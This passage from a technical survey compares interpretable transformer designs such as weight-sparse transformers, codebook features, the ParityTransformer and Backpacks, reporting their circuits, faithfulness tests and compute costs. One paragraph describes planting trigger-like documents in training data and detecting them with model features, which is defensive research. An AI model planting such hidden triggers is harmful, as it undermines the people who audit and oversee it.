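Software could summarise the curves if most had simple shapes. Among the 50 most active curves in each layer, 93% closely matched one of six standard forms, usually a cubic. However, these splines had only two intervals, so they could hardly form complicated shapes, and 63% of the curves in an untrained network also matched. In trained networks, the share that matched fell to 19% with five intervals and 13% with ten. The loss rose from 0.288 nats with two intervals to 0.312 with five and 0.371 with ten.

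Even a simple curve explains little if nobody knows what its input represents. In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, a KAN curve could show exactly how an output depends on the first number, but not how it depends on red, because green and blue also affect that number. A transformer's residual stream has the same problem on a much larger scale. Replacing the MLP layers with KAN layers does not give each feature its own dimension.

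The design also does nothing to discourage superposition in the nodes, since a KAN layer, like an MLP layer, has a limited number of them. Alves and Vicente measured the shapes of the curves, not whether the nodes that the curves connect have single meanings. Their results support the narrower claim that a KAN's curves are exact parts of its computation that a researcher can edit or delete one at a time, which is also true of ordinary weights.

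## Weight-sparse transformers

In a dense transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so a person cannot trace a circuit. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with nearly all of those connections removed. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard, but the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability.

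### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2, typically with 8 layers and a residual stream vector of 2,048 entries, called channels. The team trained them on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code that earlier OpenAI models had written.

Each training step starts with an update from AdamW, a standard optimiser. The program then keeps only the entries in each weight matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. For example, if four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7 and the rule keeps two, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A removed weight can return if a later update makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the weights that were kept, so training determines which connections remain as well as their values.

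Training begins with a dense model. The permitted number of nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero by the end. The models also keep only the largest 25% of activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but too much made it worse.

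A neuron with only a few connections cannot use a concept that is spread across many channels, so training favours giving each concept its own channel. The one component the team left dense is a table of how strongly each of the 2,048 possible tokens predicts each possible next token. The table has about 4 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning, and the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

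### Measuring the size of a circuit

To compare models, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide from a file's name whether to open it for reading or writing.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and layers' reads from and writes to residual channels. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

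The search gives every node an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data, so the node no longer carries information about the prompt. An optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce both task error and the number of nodes left on, until it finds the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. A model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in its circuits across the 20 tasks.

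By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The model could still do the task with everything outside a circuit frozen, but removing the circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the method counts. It deletes nodes but counts edges, and in a dense model the remaining nodes stay connected to all their remaining neighbours. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple stories. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was narrower.

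### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each. The one that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Given code such as print("hello, it works as follows:

1. The embedding of the token containing the opening quotation mark writes to the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read it. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
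3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it.
4. A positive copied signal makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses 9. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

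The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Each opening bracket activates a detector, and an attention head averages the detector's activation over all tokens so far. A second head predicts two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A simple list with 1 opening bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05, so the model closes it with one bracket. A nested list with 2 in 20 gives 0.10, so the model uses two. This method should fail if an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket, which would raise the simple list's average to 0.10, or if the nested list is extended to 40 tokens, which would lower its average to 0.05.

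Gao and colleagues tried both attacks on the full model, and both worked. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. Predicting a model's mistakes on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit, because a circuit can perform well on its task without reflecting how the model works.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 59 attention channels and neurons that they considered redundant, which have another 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without first knowing the task.

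The explanation of the third circuit is only partial. The circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value, and a later head uses the name to look up the type.

### Sparsity, width and training data

Making a model's weights sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Widening the model improves both if the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. Doubling the width creates twice as many neurons and four times as many possible connections, so each neuron has half as many nonzero weights on average, but there are many more ways to arrange them. On ordinary hardware, however, doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation per token.

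Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Developers usually improve models partly by using more data, so this suggests that larger sparse models may be harder to interpret. The team also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes both this limit and the high compute requirement as unsolved.

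Sparser weights tended to do worse on another measure of readability. A node is easier to explain if all that matters is whether it is on or off, so the researchers restricted each node in a circuit to two values and measured how much performance fell. The results were noisy, but among models of the same size, those with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance. Making weights sparser may therefore simplify the connections while making the activations harder to describe.

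### Why the models need so much compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If that multiplier held at larger scales, a sparse model trained with 10^25 FLOPs would only match a dense one trained with 10^22 to 10^23. The estimate is a range, not a fitted scaling law, so it doesn't show whether the multiplier grows or shrinks with scale.

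Much of the compute goes into multiplying by zero. On an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, units called Tensor Cores multiply whole blocks of numbers, including any zeros, at about 989 teraflops (trillion operations per second). When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 × 256 weights contains only about 33 nonzero weights. Software that skips the zeros has to use the rest of the chip, which runs at about 60 teraflops, so it must avoid about 94% of the work to match the Tensor Cores' speed. In practice, the team found that skipping zeros was faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

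Recent chips can also multiply up to twice as fast if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The team tried this and got less than the full twofold speedup. Even a twofold speedup would offset little of a 100-fold or greater penalty.

Training also limits the savings from sparsity. For each weight matrix, a training step performs three multiplications of about equal size. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to the layer's input, and the third calculates how each weight should change. Only the first two use the sparse weights. The third computes an update for every weight, including the zeros, because these updates determine which zeroed weights return. Even software that skipped every zero without overhead would therefore cut the computation in these steps by at most a factor of three.

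AdamW also stores two running averages for every weight, and training got worse when the researchers tried discarding most of these averages. Gradually moving from dense to sparse weights adds more dense computation.

The researchers think they can solve many of these training problems. They suggest approximating the choice of which weights to keep, or spreading it over many steps, and using an optimiser that stores less. In some experiments, making the weights sparse much faster gave a similar final loss. Many neurons become permanently inactive, and the researchers hope to reduce that number. They also hope to combine weight sparsity with mixtures of experts.

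The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. A chip designed for scattered weights would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for computation. They conclude that weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Leo Gao, who led the project, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside of the method, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

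OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to address the problem: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, and training interpretable models more efficiently. The ParityTransformer, introduced in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), also aims to make interpretable models more efficient to train.

### Bridges and larger study models

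The OpenAI team made a first attempt at explaining dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Bridges connect the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. During training, the team also ran hybrids that use the earlier layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and penalized differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

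The researchers tested this with two four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represented whether a quotation mark was single or double. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, changed the channel as if the mark were single, and used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon.

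These are only two examples, and the researchers chose the channels by hand. Each bridge also works much like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so the result is a post-hoc explanation of the dense model and may not match everything it computes. To save compute, the team suggests training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

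They also propose building a series of sparse models for study, up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If sparse and dense models learn similar circuits, researchers could use the sparse models to learn what to look for in stronger models. As evidence of similarity, the team found that sparse and dense models have difficulty with largely the same tokens.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOPs. If a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to be equally capable, matching GPT-3 would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, more than the 10^25 that Chen and colleagues assume for a modern training run. Better data and training methods since 2020 would reduce this, but training the model would probably still require a large laboratory's resources.

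### Whether the circuits are faithful

A pruned circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. Drori tested this by pruning a model for a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but the method should not find a small circuit for a behaviour the model never learned.

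Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focused on the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence.

Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is the pronoun for the first person. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model was 81% accurate when both people had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on this shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

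Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's experiments also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas the OpenAI team froze them at their average activations. Drori suspects that using averages would have produced more faithful circuits, but that these would have needed about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent. They also found that concepts in more complex circuits are often spread over several nodes that also have other uses.

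### Explaining single weights

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could explain when a weight matters across the whole range of training text. They presented this work at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*.

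The researchers set each weight in their sample to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed short Python functions to identify those places, such as one that detects the words "import" and "from". To test a function, the researchers restored the weight only where the function applied, and then only where it did not.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If restoring it only where the function applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the function accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.0008, the remaining text accounts for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function also fails if it applies to more than half of the text, because it could score well just by being broad.

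The researchers tested the functions on text that the language model had not seen. In a stricter version, a weight's average score had to pass reliably across ten further samples. The percentages of nonzero weights that passed were:

| Model | Training text | New text | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | Python code | 35% | 15% |
| Drori, sparse | Simple stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | Simple stories | 9% | 1.5% |
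| Pythia-70m, dense | Mixed text | 5% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of explainable weights about sixfold on the stricter test. Changing the language model that wrote the functions moved the scores by up to 30 percentage points but did not change how the four models ranked.

One neuron in the OpenAI model appeared to detect numbers in general. The test gave separate descriptions to the neuron's nine input weights, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

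But even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Some of these weights may have roles that the functions cannot easily express, because most functions depended only on one token or its neighbours. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. It is unknown whether the result would hold in a larger model that performs several steps of reasoning.

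### Sparse connections from dense models

Other researchers have looked for sparse connections without retraining a model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each dense weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can trace and remove it as they would a neuron in a sparse model.

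Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse ones gave a loss of 3.90 nats, which fell to 3.44 after further training of only the nonzero values. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used 21 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. On two tasks, the converted model's circuits were about as good as those of the model trained from scratch. On two others, removing the converted model's circuits affected performance, but removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch had little effect.

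This comparison favours conversion, which also benefits from all of GPT-2's original training. About a third of the weights in each model were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the comparison does not show that conversion can produce circuits as simple as theirs. The researchers also tested the method on a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

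Another possible route to a sparse model might be to delete the useless or harmful connections that superposition creates, if researchers could reliably identify them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and examined which connections between its features affect predictions and which of those effects are helpful.

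Some recent work questions whether dense models need so much untangling. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, though the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and closely related meanings. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also conclude that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their behaviour.

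If these findings hold up, weight sparsity offers less of an advantage for understanding neurons than its developers assumed. It could still help people trace the connections between neurons, because a readable neuron in a dense model may have thousands of inputs. Individual weights in dense models also seem hard to interpret: fewer than 2% of those Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined passed their stricter test.

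## Sparse bottlenecks: codebooks and the ParityTransformer

Weight-sparse transformers waste most of their computation on zeros scattered through their weights. A sparse bottleneck leaves the weights dense and restricts the information that passes between parts of the model. At each bottleneck, the model rewrites a token's vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder does the same with vectors from a model that has already been trained, but with a sparse bottleneck, the next step of the model's computation receives only the rewritten version.

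### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added bottlenecks to the outputs of attention heads or MLP layers in existing transformers, then trained the models further to adapt. Each bottleneck has a codebook, a list of vectors called codes, usually 10,000 of them. It replaces the output with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. A code is either present or absent, so weak activations cannot carry hidden information as they can in SoLU models. Choosing 8 codes from 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits.

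Adding codebooks limited to eight codes per attention head raised the loss of a 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text from 2.41 nats to 2.74. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 2.72, so the bottlenecks cancelled the benefit of having 2.6 times as many parameters. Allowing 64 codes per head lowered the larger model's loss to 2.55.

The codes were often readable, and changing them changed the output. Switching on codes associated with football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. In another test, a small transformer learned sequences produced by a machine with 100 states. Its codes identified the states with an average precision of 97%, compared with 71% for the best neurons. However, that model used only one code per bottleneck and produced valid moves between states 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the unmodified model.

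Codebooks also take up memory. Storing 10,000 codes for an output of 1,024 numbers adds about 10 million parameters per layer, or 246 million across the 24 layers of the larger model. Comparing each output with every code also takes time. The 410-million-parameter model generated text 69% more slowly with codebooks, or 51% more slowly with a faster search method. Most codes went unused in the state-machine model, where each codebook had between 11 and 3,071 active codes out of 10,000.

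### Computing directions instead of storing them

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* describes the ParityTransformer, which puts a bottleneck at the input of every MLP layer. The chip calculates each feature's direction from the feature's index number when needed, so the model does not store a dictionary of directions. The design assumes that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will produce readable features, because the model can adapt to a fixed dictionary during training.

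The direction of feature i in a space of d dimensions is

φᵢ = (1/√d) · R(M · bits(i))

Here bits(i) is the index in binary, and M is a fixed table of zeros and ones with a row for each coordinate. Each row selects some of the bits, and the coordinate's sign depends on their parity, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is even or odd. R makes the coordinate positive if the number is even and negative if it is odd.

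For a small example, take four dimensions and three-bit indices. Feature 5 is 101 in binary:

| Coordinate | Bits selected by M | Ones among them | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 1 | − |
| 2 | First and third | 2 | + |
| 3 | Second and third | 1 | − |
| 4 | All three | 2 | + |

The direction is therefore ½(−1, 1, −1, 1). Feature 6 (110 in binary) has the direction ½(1, −1, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to the first. The eight possible indices give eight directions in four dimensions, and no two have an overlap (dot product) larger than ½ in absolute value.

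The overlap of two such directions is 1 − 2Δ/d, where Δ is the number of coordinates with different signs, so it is small when about half the signs differ. The researchers took M from an error-correcting code, at the suggestion of the language model Claude Opus 4.6. A theorem from number theory guarantees that, for any two features in this code, the number of matching signs and the number of differing signs are within 2√d + 1 of each other. Dividing by d gives a maximum overlap of

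2/√d + 1/d

Any two feature directions overlap by at most about 0.06 in the model with 1,024 dimensions and 0.04 in the one with 2,048. The larger model has 32,768 features per layer, and no arrangement of that many directions could keep every overlap below about 0.02. Its table M takes up less than 6 kilobytes, whereas learned dictionaries with the same number of features would add 3.2 billion parameters to a model with 1.3 billion.

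### Finding the active features

Scoring every feature on every token would still take too much computation, so the model searches a hierarchy. The features at the top level are the coordinates of the token's vector, and the model keeps the 16 largest in absolute value. Each of these has a fixed set of children at the next level, and the model scores only those children. In a three-level version, it scores at most 4,096 of the 32,768 features at the second level and keeps 32, then scores at most 8,192 of the 131,072 at the third and keeps 64.

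A child's index is its parent's index with certain bits flipped. In the small example, flipping the last two bits of feature 5 gives feature 6. This flip multiplies any feature's direction by the same signs, (−1, −1, 1, 1). One small matrix of sign patterns therefore works for every parent, and the chip can score the children with dense multiplications, which it does best.

The search can miss a relevant feature if none of its parents is active. The researchers also chose the links between parents and children at random, so training has to fit the features' meanings to those links. In early versions, up to 90% of features never became active, similar to the unused entries in codebooks. Adjusting each feature's score for its usual mean and spread solved this.

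The MLP receives the weighted sum of the active features, rescaled to the length of the original vector. It has no other input, so any information it uses must pass through these features. The two-level models have 48 active at a time. This constraint does not apply to attention, which still takes the dense residual stream as input because bottlenecks there gave a similar loss but less readable features in early experiments. The MLP's weights are also dense, so a person can read its inputs but may not be able to tell how it uses them.

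### The cost in tokens and time

The researchers trained each ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens of web text and compared it with dense models of the same size and similar loss. The two-level models gave these results:

| | About 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer loss | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Dense loss | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Dense training tokens | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
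| Token ratio | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Total cost ratio | 13.8 | 8.1 |

In the paper's measurements at 1.3 billion parameters, a ParityTransformer takes about 8 times as much compute to train as a dense model. The paper estimates a range of 8 to 14 times at that size, but the upper figure comes from the small model. Both figures are far below the 100 to 1,000 times estimated for weight-sparse transformers.

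Adding a third level to the small model raised its time per token to 2.06 times the dense model's. The three-level model's loss of 3.133 almost exactly matched the dense baseline's, and its total cost ratio was about 19. Learned dictionaries would have been much slower, taking 16.4 times as long per token as the dense model in the three-level design and 3.15 times as long in the two-level model with 1.3 billion parameters.

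These ratios compare models of equal size, but a dense model of a different size might reach the same loss more cheaply. The 1.3-billion-parameter baseline saw only 2.3 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reanalysed an influential set of training runs and found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio holds under three ways of counting parameters. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted is

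L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For the large baseline, the last two terms add up to about 1.04 nats. The cheapest way to reach the same total is a model with about 320 million parameters trained on 7.7 billion tokens, which takes 38% less compute. Against that model, the ParityTransformer's cost ratio rises from 8 to about 13. The small baseline had about 10 tokens per parameter and was already close to the optimum, so its ratio rises only from 13.8 to about 15.

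These estimates are rough, because the formula was derived from models trained on different text with different methods. The ParityTransformers might also benefit from a different balance of model size and data. The small one was trained on nearly 100 tokens per parameter, so a larger model trained on fewer tokens might have reached the same loss with less compute.

The capability cost appears to fall with scale in the reported ratios, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Most of the apparent fall also disappears when each baseline is compute-optimal, though accounting for differences in how the baselines were trained could restore it. The large baseline completed its planned training, including the final learning-rate decay, when loss usually drops quickly. The small one stopped after 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens.

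This difference can be large. Another dense model with 1.3 billion parameters that also stopped early needed 6.82 billion tokens to reach a similar loss, 2.3 times as many as the baseline that finished. If finishing would have helped the small baseline as much, its token ratio would be about 21 instead of 9.4. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer cost about $640, so repeating the comparison at several sizes with consistent baselines would be affordable.

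### Comparison with post-hoc autoencoders

For most interpretability tests, the researchers used a second version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with extra penalties that encourage features to respond selectively and to reconstruct the original vector. Its loss was 2.842 instead of 2.808, a further multiplier of about 1.2 by the simple conversion. They compared this version with sparse autoencoders trained on the dense baseline.

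One test measured how many features the researchers had to edit to change a model's answer. For "The nurse said that", they edited features to bring the model's internal state closer to its state for a sentence about an engineer, then checked whether it preferred "he" to "she". The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders on this task and two others, choosing a name and completing a date. Its advantage was less clear on the name task, which relies mainly on attention.

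The procedure may have favoured the ParityTransformer. A single edit could replace one of its features with another, which would take two edits in an autoencoder. The researchers also chose which layers to edit by testing edits at every token position, but then edited only the last token. For pronouns and dates, this meant editing the dense model at layer 1, where the last token may not yet have received the relevant information from earlier words.

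The ParityTransformer also did better than the dense model at steering, in which researchers activate features to make a model write about a chosen concept. Its highest average concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the dense model, and its writing stayed fluent under stronger steering. But neither method worked well on average, since the scale ran from 0 to 2 and 0.5 meant "very subtle hints". The researchers steered the ParityTransformer at every layer and the dense model at one because these approaches had worked best for each in early tests.

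The ParityTransformer scored 0.802 on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to identify a property such as a text's language. A standard top-k autoencoder scored 0.786, and a Matryoshka autoencoder, whose dictionary contains smaller nested dictionaries, scored 0.769. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly ran the same kind of test on one autoencoder in a different model and found that differences smaller than 0.012 to 0.035, depending on how many features the test used, could be chance. The ParityTransformer's lead may therefore not be real.

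The ParityTransformer's features were harder to explain than those of the two autoencoders. It scored 0.796 on an automated test of explanations, similar to the one used on the Sparse Transformer's neurons, while the autoencoders scored 0.859 and 0.891. Both gaps are well above 0.016, the smallest difference Chanin considers reliable on this test. But autoencoders trained on random networks score almost as well on such tests as those trained on real ones, so a high score does not show that features reflect what a model has learned.

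The clearest advantage was in feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for animals and another for dogs, and text about a dog should activate both. If the dog feature's direction also includes the animal direction, the dog feature can represent the dog on its own. The reconstruction is equally good and uses fewer features, but the animal feature no longer responds to dogs, so someone using it to find text about animals would miss text about dogs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that training for sparsity encourages absorption.

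The ParityTransformer had almost no absorption, possibly because its fixed directions cannot shift to include one another. It had less absorption than the Matryoshka autoencoder, although Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a standard set of tests, found that Matryoshka autoencoders had the least of the seven kinds it compared.

In a test of practical use, the small model was trained on documents in which the word "confidential" followed "deploy", and its features were then used to search for 100 of those documents among 12,800 clean ones. Its features worked about as well as those from autoencoders, and especially well in later layers, though most of the documents retrieved were clean. A developer with a ParityTransformer could run this search without training a separate autoencoder for each layer.

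## Redesigned attention and residual streams

The designs so far mostly change a transformer's MLP layers or its weights. Tracing a prediction also means following information between tokens and between layers. Because all layers share the residual stream, someone who understood each neuron could still struggle to tell which earlier word or layer a piece of information came from. Bilinear attention simplifies the algebra of attention but does not change the residual stream. Backpacks, the Dual-Stream Transformer and the Prototype Transformer restrict the routes information can take. All the evidence on them comes from models with fewer than 400 million parameters.

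### Backpack language models

The model that Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Backpack Language Models* gives each token in its vocabulary 16 fixed vectors, called senses. It predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the senses of all the tokens so far:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the token at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its weight, which depends on the whole context. Because the model only adds up the weighted senses, each sense shifts the prediction in the same direction in every text. For example, a sense that adds 2 to the score of "fiction" at full weight adds 1 at half weight.

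One sense of "science" raises the probability of words such as "fiction" and "denial", another of "replication", and another of "settled". These senses are ways the word affects prediction rather than dictionary meanings. Editing a sense changes the model's behaviour wherever the word appears. When the researchers replaced the Apple component of the senses of "MacBook" with HP, the model wrote about HP's MacBook. They also found that one sense of many job titles carried a gender stereotype. After these titles, the more likely of "he" and "she" was on average 4.34 times as likely as the other, and removing that sense cut the ratio to 2.88. A similar edit to an ordinary transformer's word vectors reduced that model's ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

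However, an ordinary transformer inside the Backpack computes the weights. A person can see exactly how much each sense contributed to a prediction, but not why it received that weight.

The senses also take up parameters. Hewitt and colleagues compared each Backpack with a transformer the size of the one inside it:

| Transformer | Backpack | Transformer perplexity | Backpack perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
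| 30 million | 40 million | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| 70 million | 100 million | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| 124 million | 170 million | 20.2 | 20.1 |

At the largest size, the Backpack needed 37% more parameters to match the transformer's loss. It did better than the transformer on a test of long-range dependencies but worse on a test of grammar, where it scored 76.3% and the transformer scored 81.9%. At smaller sizes, the extra parameters gave the Backpack a clear advantage over the transformer, but this had almost disappeared by 170 million parameters. Running the Backpack takes less extra compute than its parameter count suggests, because a developer can compute the senses once after training and then look them up.

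*Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) compared models of equal size. At about 350 million parameters, the original Backpack had a perplexity of 20.48 on web text, against 18.02 for a transformer. That gap of 0.13 nats in loss corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 2 by the simple conversion.

Their improved version allows negative weights, so the context can subtract a sense of a word instead of only reducing its weight to zero. In a sentence about finance, for example, the weight on the river sense of "bank" fell to −0.50. The change closed 31% of the perplexity gap at 70 million parameters and 21% at 350 million, but training was 12–16% slower than for the original Backpack.

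Most of the remaining gap seems to come from lost depth. The 70-million-parameter Backpack had 8 layers instead of the transformer's 14, to make room for the senses. A transformer with only 8 layers had a perplexity of 23.38 on Wikipedia text, almost the same as the improved Backpack's 23.52. Adding an MLP after the sum lowered the Backpack's perplexity to 23.09, but the senses' contributions no longer added up to the prediction.

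The senses displaced 6 of 14 layers in the small model and 6 of 24 in the large one. If the number stays at six, deeper models would lose a smaller share of their layers, and the multiplier could fall. The shrinking advantage in Hewitt and colleagues' results suggests the opposite. Skianis and colleagues leave the question open for models with billions of parameters.

### The Dual-Stream Transformer

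In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split the residual stream into two vectors. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLP layers add to it. Both kinds of layer can read the sum of the two, but attention copies content between positions only from the token stream. In one version the token stream never changes, so attention can copy only information about the original tokens, much as in a Backpack.

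The design also limits how attention heads exchange information. Each head works on its own slice of the vector, and an ordinary transformer then mixes the slices freely. Suppose two heads hold (1, 2) and (3, 0). The main options for computing the first head's new values are:

- Independent mixing uses only the head's own numbers, 1 and 2, in any linear combination.
- Kronecker mixing adds up whole slices, with one weight for each pair of heads. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the result is (1, 2) + 0.5 · (3, 0) = (2.5, 2).
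- Dense mixing can combine all four numbers in any way, as in an ordinary transformer.

With eight heads and a width of 512, independent mixing needs 32,768 weights, Kronecker mixing needs 64, and dense mixing needs 262,144. The 64 Kronecker weights fit in a small table showing how much each head passes to every other. Kerce and Fox present the options as steps from least to most expressive, but Kronecker mixing, unlike independent mixing, cannot rearrange the numbers within a head's slice.

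They trained models with about 29 million parameters on grade-school teaching materials:

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in MLP layers | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 8% |

More than half of the 8% comes from isolating the channels of the MLP layers, not from the attention heads.

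The percentages don't include the effect of separating the streams, because all four models already had separate streams. In another experiment, which used Kronecker mixing, separating the streams raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3%. If the two effects combine, the total increase over an ordinary transformer is about 6% with Kronecker mixing and 12% with fully independent mixing. These figures are uncertain, because an experiment on the number of heads gives a loss of 2.84 for what appears to be the same Kronecker configuration that scored 2.48 in the table. That discrepancy is six times as large as the gap between Kronecker and dense mixing.

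Some parts of the model became easier to interpret. The Kronecker tables showed one head acting as a hub that exchanged information with many others. Heads also specialised more. In a model with independent attention, one head picked out the word that a pronoun referred to 48.3% of the time, while in the dense model several heads each did so 25–30% of the time. Deleting the token stream raised the loss by 36% and deleting the context stream raised it by 9.5%, so the two streams have different functions. The larger increase is unsurprising, since the token stream holds the model's main record of the input.

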